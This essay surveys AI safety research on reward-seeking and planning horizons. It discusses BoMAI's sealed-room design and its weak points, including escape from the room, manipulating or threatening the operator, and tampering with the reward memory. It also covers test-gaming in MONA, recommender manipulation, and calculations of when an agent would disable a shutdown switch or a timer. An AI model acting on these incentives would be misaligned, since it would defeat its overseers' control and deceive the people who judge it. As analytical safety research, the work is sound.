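
AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but a trained agent may not. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a "reward optimizer", which Turner defines as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Reward determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens in training, but the resulting agent may pursue the task, or something associated with it, without caring about the reward signal. One of Cohen's interviewers compares this to breeding from whichever dog in a litter performs best at a task. The descendants become good at the task without having to know that anyone was selecting them.

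Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each of them 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds learning what counts as success, which it can only do from something it observes, such as the score. Whether or not we call that observation "reward", the agent treats it as evidence about its goal, and the agent can interfere with the physical process that produces it. Cohen also doubts that an agent could accumulate reward much better than any person across many kinds of task without trying to. Cohen accepts that this is possible for narrow tasks such as chess, and regards the claim that an agent "just wants to win at chess" as another way of saying that Assumption 3 fails.

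The video game example shows that a versatile agent must learn from a signal, but not that it must value the signal. A person who heats a room until the thermometer reads 20 degrees is using the reading as evidence, and gains nothing by warming the thermometer with a match. The argument depends on whether the agent's goal has content of its own, like the wish for a warm room, or is simply to obtain whatever determines the signal. If the goal has its own content, the agent learns from the experiment with the sheet of paper only that the camera is easy to fool. If the goal is to obtain whatever determines the signal, the agent learns that its goal was the number all along.

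Human evolution seems to support Turner, because natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make this their aim. Cohen attributes this to the slowness of evolution, which tests behaviour only in real lives and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations and correct a misleading proxy before the agent met a case where the proxy fails.

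This reply concerns training methods that use a world-model, but in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust a network towards whatever behaviour earned more reward, without using a model to predict consequences. The two positions are therefore partly about different systems. Universal agents do all their planning with world-models, so they are closer to the systems Cohen has in mind.

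Recent experiments suggest that training can push language models towards pursuing reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. They then measured how often the models followed the grader's supposed preferences when these conflicted with the wishes of users or developers. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. In a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards, the average shift in favour of the grader was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. These results count against the view that trained models are indifferent to reward. They do not show how horizon length affects reward-seeking, because the experiments varied what the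 models believed about the grader and not how far ahead they planned.

### A proposal to restrict long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that an advanced system that aims to maximize reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they will at some point withhold that reward. They extend this concern to long-term planning agents in general, so their policy proposal doesn't depend on trained agents pursuing reward in particular. Because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents of this kind, they propose prohibiting developers from building such agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

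Such a rule needs a definition of "long-term". In the interview, Cohen finds it hard to imagine a takeover by an agent that optimizes only the next hour's rewards, provided the agent can't prolong the hour, but he is nervous about how much longer the horizon could safely be. The limit would have to be set in hours rather than steps, since a controller that acts a thousand times a second takes 1.1 million steps in under 19 minutes.

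## Combining short episodes with a sealed room

An agent that maximizes only the next hour's rewards can still gain from seizing control of them if it can do so within the hour. If a takeover needed twenty minutes and an internet connection, the agent would get forty minutes of maximum reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that can't affect the world outside its room until all the rewards it maximizes have arrived. Like AIXI, BoMAI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run.

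### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer stands in a room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator enters a text in reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The room has one door, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses a button to open the door early, the computer first fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. Cohen and colleagues include a person because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, have no automatic test, not because the computer needs a guard. For simpler tasks, a machine could give the rewards.

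Cohen and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can influence what, to explain why power outside the room is useless to BoMAI. In the diagram, BoMAI's actions during an episode affect the state of the room, which affects the observations and rewards. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes. An action in episode 7 can therefore affect the outside world through what the operator does after leaving, and the outside world can affect rewards from episode 8 onwards. But the action can't affect episode 7's rewards through the outside world, and BoMAI considers only episode 7's rewards when it chooses the action. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, including power over the operator.

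Short episodes would not be enough without the sealed room. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei have proposed a debate format in which two AI systems argue about a yes-or-no question and a human judge picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning a single debate. Cohen (2019), in the discussion thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, points out that either system could still gain by getting someone to build another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and settles the debate in that system's favour.

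The sealed room would not be enough without short episodes either. An agent with a long horizon could benefit in later episodes by persuading the operator to carry out a plan after leaving the room. Ordinary discounting doesn't remove this incentive. At the last step of an episode, an agent with γ = 0.99 puts 99% of its total weight on rewards in later episodes.

### A planner and a human mentor

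Before each episode, BoMAI selects the most probable world-model given everything that happened in earlier episodes. It then follows the plan with the highest expected total reward for the episode under that model. AIXI instead averages over all world-models.

Since an episodic planner has no reason to explore for the sake of later episodes, Cohen and colleagues add a separate rule that sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses the actions in BoMAI's place. The mentor is a different person from the operator. The probability of a handover before episode i is

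$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

Here IG is the expected information gain, or how much BoMAI expects a mentor-led episode to shift its beliefs about the environment and how the mentor acts. The constant η determines how readily BoMAI hands control to the mentor. Suppose BoMAI is evenly split between two world-models, a mentor-led episode would show which is right, and η is 0.1. The information gain is then 0.69, so the mentor takes over with a probability of about 7%. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of one world-model, the probability falls to about 0.6%.

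Cohen chose a human mentor to do the exploring because the mentor tries only what a person would try, whereas an agent that explored thoroughly on its own would also try catastrophic actions.

The capability theorems assume that BoMAI gives some prior weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. They also require a prior with finite entropy, which means that BoMAI starts with a finite amount to learn. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the handover probabilities have a finite expected sum:

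$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2\ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator is the product of the prior weights of the mentor's policy and the true environment. The proof works because, in each episode, BoMAI learns on average at least the handover probability times the information gain. This product is at least the square of the handover probability divided by η, and the total BoMAI learns can't exceed what there was to learn.

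The handover probability therefore goes to zero, but the mentor may never become entirely unnecessary. For example, if the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes on average, and that number would grow slowly without limit. The bound can also be enormous. If the mentor's policy and the true environment each had a prior weight of 2 to the power −100, dividing by both weights would multiply the bound by about 10^60.

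BoMAI's predictions for the coming episode also approach the true probabilities, both for its own plan and for the mentor's behaviour. Its expected reward per episode therefore comes to match or exceed the mentor's, with any shortfall tending to zero. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence and expect BoMAI to do far better in practice, because people don't learn everything they could from their observations. For instance, if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking treatments even if the mentor knew little about the subject.

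### The memory cell

The theorems guarantee accurate predictions only for behaviour that BoMAI or the mentor would choose. Two world-models can make the same predictions about all of that behaviour but different predictions about an untried plan.

Cohen and colleagues point out a danger that arises because the computer has to store each reward somewhere. One world-model can treat the reward as the number the operator enters, while another treats it as the number a certain memory cell holds later, perhaps after the operator has left. As with the magic box and the camera, both models fit the agent's experience until someone tampers with the memory cell.

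Suppose the operator usually gives a reward of 0.6. According to the memory-cell model, BoMAI could get 1 instead by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually overwrite the cell. An agent that planned with this world-model would again have an interest in the outside world, even though the causal diagram has not changed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram is not enough to infer that the agent will behave safely.

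A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that a theorem about the long run could ignore this problem. Each time BoMAI tried to tamper with the cell and failed, the memory-cell model would lose probability, so it could mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times. Cohen wanted a proof that did not depend on BoMAI trying dangerous plans and failing. The commenter's argument also does not cover a successful attempt, which would make the memory-cell model look right. The proof Cohen and colleagues eventually published excludes this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

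### A penalty on memory

Their remedy is to make BoMAI start with a strong bias against world-models that simulate the outside world during an episode. Each world-model is a program with two working tapes, one with ℓ memory cells and one with no limit. While an episode is running, the program must produce observations and rewards using only the limited tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but can't output anything. The prior weight of a world-model ν is proportional to a penalty that grows with the length of the limited tape:

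$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

A program that describes the real situation needs only a fairly short limited tape, because the room can be in only finitely many states and the program can compute what happened outside after the episode ends. A memory-cell model has to predict outside events during the episode, because the rewards it outputs then depend on what the operator will do afterwards. If this prediction took 100 extra cells, a β of 0.5 would reduce the model's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

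Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some real quantity that the current episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. The number the operator enters is such a quantity. Their *Space Requirements Assumption* is that any world-model that is not benign, but predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour almost perfectly from now on, needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.

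The safety theorem follows from this assumption and two results about learning. BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate. If β is small enough, BoMAI also probably stops choosing models that need more memory than the true environment. By the assumption, any accurate model that remains is benign. The probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign world-models therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0. An agent that plans with a benign world-model has no incentive to change the outside world, so Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "probably asymptotically unambitious".

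For any particular β, BoMAI may still have some probability of returning to harmful world-models forever. Even if it settles on benign ones, the theorem does not bound how many episodes this takes.

The memory penalty might have to be very harsh. In the proof, the chance that BoMAI keeps choosing models that need more memory than the true environment is at most those models' combined prior weight divided by the true environment's weight. Suppose the prior gives each program a share before applying the memory penalty, and the true environment's program has a share of 2 to the power −1,000. The bound then guarantees a risk below one in a thousand only when β is below about 2 to the power −1,010. One extra memory cell would then count against a model as much as 1,010 bits of contrary evidence. A milder penalty might work, but nobody can calculate the safe value without knowing the true environment's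 weight. A harsh penalty also slows learning, because BoMAI needs more evidence before it adopts an accurate model that uses more memory.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, specify the prior completely. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more memory cell. The 2021 prior therefore penalizes the tape length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. They prove that this prior has finite entropy, which the capability theorems need. The 2019 paper required finite entropy but did not prove it for a specific prior. The 2021 paper still assumes the Space Requirements Assumption without proving it.

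### Evidence for the assumption

To test whether larger environments take more memory to model, Cohen and colleagues used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and environment size by the number of variables that describe the environment's state.

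| State variables | Width of the smallest above-median network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

Larger environments generally go with wider networks, but this only weakly supports the assumption. Programmers may have chosen wider networks than they needed, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as size, as the last row suggests. The networks were also trained to act well, whereas the assumption concerns predicting what happens. Cohen and colleagues present the data mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption. They suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

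Simulating more of the world may not always take more memory overall, because a program could use less elsewhere. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a world-model that steers BoMAI by falsely predicting zero reward for actions that don't serve some hidden goal. BoMAI would never take those actions, so it would never discover the error. The program could therefore skip the computation needed to predict their real results. Cohen replied that if the program selects actions for their effects outside the room, then its rewards depend on the outside world, and the assumption excludes it.

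That exchange concerned an earlier version of BoMAI, whose prior penalized computing time. The objection is weaker against a memory penalty, because a program can reuse the same memory for each prediction. Skipping some predictions reduces the memory it needs only if those predictions required the most.

### Before BoMAI has learned enough

The safety theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes, and one might be enough for a disaster. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards for the episode, and that mentor-led episodes could help teach it this. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn about the door long before it learns enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

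In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano worried that a short program might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve and gain control of the program's output. These beings could predict the operator's behaviour accurately until BoMAI relied on the program, then give false predictions that led BoMAI to manipulate the operator for their own benefit. For the version then under discussion, Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such programs would dominate at some point, and conceded that this was very high.

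Cohen and colleagues later replaced that prior with the memory penalty, but this doesn't obviously solve the problem. The new prior doesn't penalize memory used between episodes, when a program could simulate an entire civilization. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't exclude such a program, because it covers only models that stay accurate from now on, and this one would become inaccurate at the moment of betrayal. BoMAI would lower the program's probability only after the betrayal had done its damage.

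A longer period of mentoring would not resolve the problem. Cohen considered letting the mentor lead a fixed number of episodes at the start, but acknowledged that BoMAI would then also take longer to predict the results of its own plans accurately. Cohen added that any harmful world-model left by then would have to be inaccurate, so BoMAI would be dangerous in the way a confused self-driving car is.

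### Persuading the operator

Nothing in the design stops BoMAI from manipulating the operator during the episode. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, and to give correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as an existential danger, because people could discover a faulty answer later and adjust the set-up. After a bad proposal, for example, a better-informed team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next one.

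In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai objected that manipulation could have effects outside the room that BoMAI never aimed for. To get high rewards, BoMAI might convince the operator of a world view that the operator then spreads to others, and a persuasive enough bad idea could permanently limit what humanity achieves. Cohen replied that extreme outcomes are unlikely when nothing is optimizing for them. BoMAI gets no reward for what the operator believes after leaving, and most people with an unusual conviction can't take over the world.

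A commenter argued that repeated adjustment could itself be risky. Suppose there are 50 equally likely ways to manipulate an operator, and one would be catastrophic. The risk is 2% if the designers abandon the project after the first manipulation, but it reaches 40% after 20 rounds if they block each method they discover and try again. Cohen disagreed that the danger grows in this way, again because BoMAI would not select methods for their effects outside the room. Cohen also suggested adding a second operator who would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and could only end the episode.

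BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than deception, but doubt that such a threat would be credible. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognizes the threat and ignores everything BoMAI proposed during the episode, including advice that seemed harmless.

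### How perfect the room must be

Cohen and colleagues' design for the room puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and an outer concrete box with a metal cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises while the door is locked, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's risk much smaller than a coal miner's, and they think a nation or a large company could easily afford the installation.

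They assume that information can travel only through matter, vibrations in matter, light or gravitational waves. The main difficulty is that the glass box needs a solid support, which could carry vibrations. They propose damping the vibrations and masking the rest with noise, but do not solve the engineering problem. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, though a typical person stops only one every few years.

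A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* would not trust any such room to hold a superintelligent system, because a proof that nothing can escape depends on its assumptions about physics being correct. The commenter thought the design's safety came mostly from the operator being easy to manipulate. On this view, BoMAI will not attempt anything harder than getting maximum reward from the operator, so a stricter operator makes escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, arguing that the safety comes from BoMAI having no goals outside the room, but agreed that the commenter would be right if the room were not secure.

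We can work out how much depends on the room. Suppose BoMAI has m steps left and normally earns r per step. An escape attempt would cost it one step's reward, succeed with probability q and, if successful, bring the maximum reward at each remaining step. If a failed attempt has no further cost, trying is better when

$$q\,(m-1)(1-r)>r$$

With 100 steps left, an agent that earns 0.5 per step would try to escape if it saw more than about a 1% chance of success. At 0.9 per step, it would need a chance of more than 9%, and at 0.99 even certain success would not be enough. A generous operator therefore reduces the incentive to escape, as the commenter suggested. But if BoMAI knows that escape is impossible, it has no incentive to try, however low the operator's rewards are.

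### Answers that a person can check and carry out

BoMAI can help the outside world only by telling the operator something worth acting on, but its reward depends on what the operator thinks of the answer before leaving the room. In the thread, Christiano called this the main problem with the design's competitiveness. People who relied on answers that merely looked good would fall behind others who used less restricted AI advisers.

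Sometimes the correct answer would reduce BoMAI's reward. One commenter imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If 20 steps remained after the answer, each usually earning a reward of 0.8, BoMAI would lose 16 in reward by correctly answering "yes" and sending the operator to hospital. Cohen conceded that the design suits only tasks that the operator can reward without leaving. Letting the operator enter a single reward that ends the episode would at least remove the incentive to keep the conversation going.

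Cohen's main answer to Christiano is that people can use BoMAI repeatedly. A cancer researcher could ask it for a proposal, test the proposal outside the room, and return better able to judge the next one. A commenter objected that when each answer and each criticism is optimized to sound good, people may have to search an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments to find the correct ones.

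Cohen and colleagues responded in 2021 with two variants of BoMAI. One puts two debating systems and the human judge in the sealed room, and both systems lose if the door opens early. Each system then has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes but none to seize power outside the room. This helps only if false arguments are easier to refute than to defend.

The other variant replaces the operator's reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability that it will happen. BoMAI tries to maximize the expected logarithm of the probability that the operator gives to the actual outcome. If the event will happen, raising the operator's estimate from 50% to 80% improves the score by 0.47. BoMAI predicts the outcomes with a model in which they don't depend on its actions, so it has no incentive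 to rig them. The variant still needs the sealed room, because without it BoMAI could improve the score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

A commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* expected the owners of such a system to have a strong incentive to remove the restrictions and run it continuously, especially if rival countries were competing for power. Cohen replied that people who believed the restrictions were preventing human extinction would keep them, and that any pressure to build something more dangerous would exist even without BoMAI.

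## Harm that fits inside a short horizon

An agent with a short horizon can still do serious harm if it isn't confined to a sealed room. Some harmful actions pay off soon enough to attract even an agent that counts only the next reward. Others do most of their damage after the agent's horizon ends, so the agent has no reason to avoid that damage.

### Influence over people's preferences

Researchers disagree about the horizons of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Some want the systems to stay myopic so that they gain nothing by changing users' tastes. Others have found systems that influence people while looking only one step ahead, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reconciles these views by separating three effects of the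 horizon. In its model, the way a person evaluates outcomes can change over time, and the system influences the person if this change differs from what would have happened had the system done nothing.

One effect of a short horizon is to limit what a system can do. If manipulating someone's preferences takes ten steps, a system that optimizes over five steps can't do so during training. A longer horizon adds new kinds of influence without removing the quick ones.

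The horizon also determines whether influencing a user makes up for an initial loss of reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one gives it 100. If doing nothing gives 0, influencing Bob yields the same total reward as doing nothing over two steps, and more over three or more. With geometric discounting, it yields more at any γ above one half. A system with γ = 0 would not show Bob the first conspiracy theory, but if he were already a believer, it would keep showing them to him because each one would immediately give it 100.

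Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible ways of evaluating outcomes and can't change back. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, influencing the person becomes optimal at a long enough horizon, because the system gives up reward only once to make the change and the gain keeps growing.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can hide the long-term downsides of influence. Clickbait attracts more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves users disillusioned and less engaged later. Suppose news earns 1 per step, while clickbait earns 2 once and only 0.5 per step afterwards. Clickbait is the better choice if γ is below two-thirds, an effective horizon of three steps. A system with γ = 0 always chooses clickbait, and a far-sighted one keeps showing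 news. But if the far-sighted system has a fixed lifetime, it does best by showing news until the last step and then switching to clickbait, much as agents with a limited budget take more risks near the end of a run.

The system with γ = 0 gains nothing from its users' disillusionment, which is only a side effect. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a narrower definition of incentive that excludes such side effects. Under this definition, an agent has an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They point out that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. A recommender's effect on its users' trust doesn't meet that condition, since the system can destroy that trust without having an incentive to.

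A causal path can also fit inside a single step. Suppose Bob rates the first conspiracy theory after it has changed his mind instead of before. The system then earns a reward of 100 immediately, so it has an incentive to change his mind even at γ = 0.

### Tampering in a single step

The same holds for any tampering that takes one step and gives up no other reward, now or later. Suppose an agent can raise its current reward from 0.6 to 1 this way. It gains 0.4 at every γ, including 0, so shortening the horizon can't remove the incentive. If the tampering also raises all later rewards from 0.6 to 1, the gain grows with the horizon. It is 0.4/(1−γ), or 40 at γ = 0.99.

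Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a related result for myopic training, which optimizes only the next reward. The resulting agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current reward. In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, which increases reward only at the second step. Myopic training prevented this, but it can't stop the model from gaming the second step alone by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

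*MONA* defines a step as lasting until the agent receives a reward or a response that it could act on, so writing a whole program or a long business plan can be one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can often detect single-step tricks more easily than multi-step ones, and they advise designers not to make a step larger than people can accurately evaluate. A myopic objective offers little protection if the agent can do something in one step that its overseers don't understand.

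Like the threat of shutdown, a later penalty does little to deter a short-sighted agent, and at γ = 0 it has no effect however large it is. To deter such an agent, people have to detect the tampering and reduce the reward within the same step.

### Lasting damage for a small gain

An agent may also damage something it would need later. In *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) study an environment that can be prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, the agent can act cautiously for a modest reward, or exploit it for a higher reward and risk a collapse. The degraded environment gives no reward.

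Let δ be the chance that exploitation causes a collapse at each step, and x the cautious reward as a fraction of the higher one. If the environment never recovers, their equations imply that caution is better when

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{(1-\delta)(1-x)}{\delta\,x}$$

The left side is the effective horizon. The table shows how long it has to be.

| Chance of collapse per step | Effective horizon needed if caution halves the reward | If caution costs a tenth of the reward |
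|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 steps | 1 step |
| 1% | 99 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.1% | 999 steps | 111 steps |

When caution halves the reward, the horizon needed for the agent to prefer caution equals the average number of rewards it would otherwise collect before the collapse. An agent with a 100-step horizon will therefore accept a 0.1% risk of collapse at every step, even though permanent collapse is then practically certain in the long run. At γ = 0, the agent exploits the environment whenever the higher reward times its probability exceeds the cautious reward.

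A long horizon doesn't guarantee caution either. Suppose the chance of collapse is 10%, caution halves the reward, and a degraded environment has a 20% chance of recovering at each step. Exploitation then earns 60% of the high reward on average, compared with 50% for caution. Even an agent that doesn't discount prefers exploitation, which leaves the environment degraded a third of the time.

The same trade-off arises without any risk when an agent can use up something that would otherwise grow. The general rule in *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate and to collect the reward once the two are equal. In reinforcement learning, the discount rate is −ln γ. For example, an agent might have a stock that grows by 1% per step and that it can cash in once, for a reward equal to the stock's size. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step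 multiplies the reward's present value by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so the agent cashes in the stock immediately.

Most natural stocks grow more slowly as they approach a maximum size. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) considers an economy that depends on such a resource and finds that the best plan preserves the stock in the long run only if the resource's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. Suppose a fish stock grows by 5% per step when small, and this rate falls linearly to zero at the maximum size. If reward is proportional to the catch, Tannira and Bettencourt's rule implies that an agent with γ = 0.99 keeps the stock at about 40% of the maximum. At γ = 0.96 it keeps less than 10%, and at 0.95 it catches every fish. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar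 problem, in which a learning agent can almost always increase its immediate reward by harvesting more.

Short-horizon agents are dangerous because they have little reason to conserve resources. The instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to fear that they would accumulate resources, but they have little reason to do that either.

In all these cases, the damage eventually lowers the agent's own reward, so a long enough horizon can give it a reason to be careful. A longer horizon gives no such reason if the damage affects only other people or later tasks. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to carry a box across a room and has no reason to spare a vase in its path. They propose also rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, some of which would need the vase.

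This extra concern for the future also gives the agent an incentive to interfere with people. If a person in the room is eating, later tasks that involve the food will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by comparing the agent with one that does nothing, and giving no extra credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In their simulated grid worlds, the agent interfered without this comparison, but with it avoided both interference and unnecessary damage. They prove that the comparison removes the incentive to interfere when the outcomes of actions are certain.

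### Why a medium horizon can be the most dangerous

Shortening an agent's horizon can therefore make it more dangerous. With an unlimited horizon, an agent whose reward includes every harm we care about takes all the consequences of its actions into account. As its horizon shrinks, it begins to sacrifice the distant future for short-term benefits. Its incentive to carry out a destructive plan disappears only when the horizon is too short for the plan to increase its total reward.

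A simple model shows both limits. Suppose a project takes T steps, brings a one-time gain of G at the end and then causes a loss of D at every later step. An agent with m steps left and no discounting does better by carrying out the project when

$$T\le m<T+\frac{G}{D}$$

If the project takes 100 steps, yields a reward of 50 and then reduces reward by 0.1 per step, the agent chooses it when its horizon is at least 100 steps but less than 600. With 50 steps left, the agent can't finish in time, and with 1,000 left, it rejects the project because the later losses total 90, which is more than the gain of 50.

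Greater capability reduces the lower limit. If the agent learns to finish the same project in 10 steps, the dangerous range becomes 10 to 510 steps, and a horizon of 50 steps is no longer safe. If it can finish in a single step, no horizon is short enough to be safe. A more capable agent may also find projects with larger gains, which would raise the upper limit.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of influence over people. In one of their environments, influence is impossible within one step. Within two steps it is possible but earns −20, compared with 2 for doing nothing. Later it brings rewards that start high and shrink at each step, so influence is optimal at intermediate horizons but not at long ones. They also show that, in contrived environments, the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times as the horizon grows.

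With geometric discounting, there is a lower limit only if the agent has to give up some reward first. Otherwise, the delay reduces the gain and the later losses by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent chooses the project at every γ above zero for which G exceeds γD/(1−γ). If the agent had to give up a reward of 1 at the start in the example above, the project would be worthwhile only at effective horizons between about 26 and 490 steps.

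If the agent's reward leaves out the harm, D is zero and the agent carries out the project at any horizon of at least T steps. Shortening the horizon then helps only once it falls below T. An experiment in *MONA* shows this pattern. An agent in a grid world earns reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The fully myopic agent behaved as intended, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice.

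A designer who doesn't know whether the agent's goals are good therefore can't tell whether moderately shortening its horizon would help. Doing so could remove a bad agent's reason for a slow takeover, but it could also make a good agent stop taking care of things that matter later.

An agent with a very short horizon can still do serious harm, because its reward has to arrive within the horizon but the damage can come later. The agent that catches every fish gets its reward immediately, however long the stock would have taken to recover. A very short horizon is safe only if the agent can't do anything within it that is both rewarding and seriously harmful, which depends on the agent's powers as well as its objective.

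Designers would have to know several things to find the point where a short horizon becomes safe: how quickly the agent could benefit from any seriously harmful plan, including plans nobody has thought of, what it would give up to pursue each one, and how likely it thinks each is to succeed. Tests can show that a given horizon is too long, but even if they find no harmful plan, a more capable agent might still find one. All this assumes that the agent is as short-sighted as its objective suggests, which isn't true of every design that looks myopic.

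### Faster agents and clock time

Speed is one capability that moves the lower limit. Suppose a harmful plan takes 100 hours of work at a human pace, plus two hours of waiting for deliveries and replies that the agent can't speed up.

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Time the plan takes |
|---|---|
| Same speed | 102 hours |
| 10 times as fast | 12 hours |
| 100 times as fast | 3 hours |
| 1,000 times as fast | 2 hours and 6 minutes |

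A horizon of one day rules out the plan for the slowest agent but not for the others. A horizon of one hour rules it out at any speed, because the plan includes two hours of waiting. Slow processes in the outside world can therefore be a more dependable limit than the amount of work, unless the agent finds a plan that avoids them.

A limit measured in steps covers less clock time as the agent gets faster, so it further restricts plans that have to wait for the outside world. It doesn't further restrict plans that depend only on the agent's own actions, such as breaking into a poorly protected computer that responds immediately. A faster agent completes these plans sooner, which leaves people less time to notice and intervene.

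Speed also strengthens the incentive for self-preservation within a fixed period. Suppose an agent has ten minutes left and earns reward at a steady rate, but people may switch it off before it earns anything. If disabling the switch takes two minutes, during which the agent earns nothing, doing so raises its expected reward only if the risk of shutdown exceeds 20%. If it takes six seconds, the risk only has to exceed 1%.

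## How far-sighted behaviour can come from short-sighted designs

The short-horizon agents discussed so far are as short-sighted as their designers intended. But a design can specify a short horizon and still produce an agent that gives up immediate reward for a much later benefit. This can happen even if the agent follows its objective perfectly, although most of the known cases depend on how people train the agent or how it reasons about copies of itself.

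### Moving the end of the period

Suppose an agent maximizes its reward until a timer signals that an hour has passed. If the agent can block the signal, the period continues and later rewards count too. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen therefore suggests judging such a design by how long the agent would take to disable the timer, not to seize power. If seizing power would take a month but the agent can disable the timer in ten minutes, the one-hour limit offers no protection. The agent would also have a new reason to stop people from repairing the timer.

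We can estimate how strong the incentive is. Suppose the agent earns a steady reward, interfering with the timer takes k steps without reward, and success adds N steps to the period. The agent loses least by waiting until just before the signal. If it succeeds with probability q and failure has no further cost, interfering pays when

$$qN>k$$

An agent that could spend ten minutes to gain an extra day of reward would try if it estimated more than a 0.7% chance of success. The size of the steady reward cancels out of this calculation, so increasing it doesn't deter the agent.

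Discounting within the period weakens the incentive to interfere with the timer. If interfering is certain to work and extends the period forever, the agent gains from it under the same condition as from a k-step detour that doubles its reward per step. But as with an off-switch, if the agent can stop the timer without losing any reward, it gains by doing so at any γ above zero.

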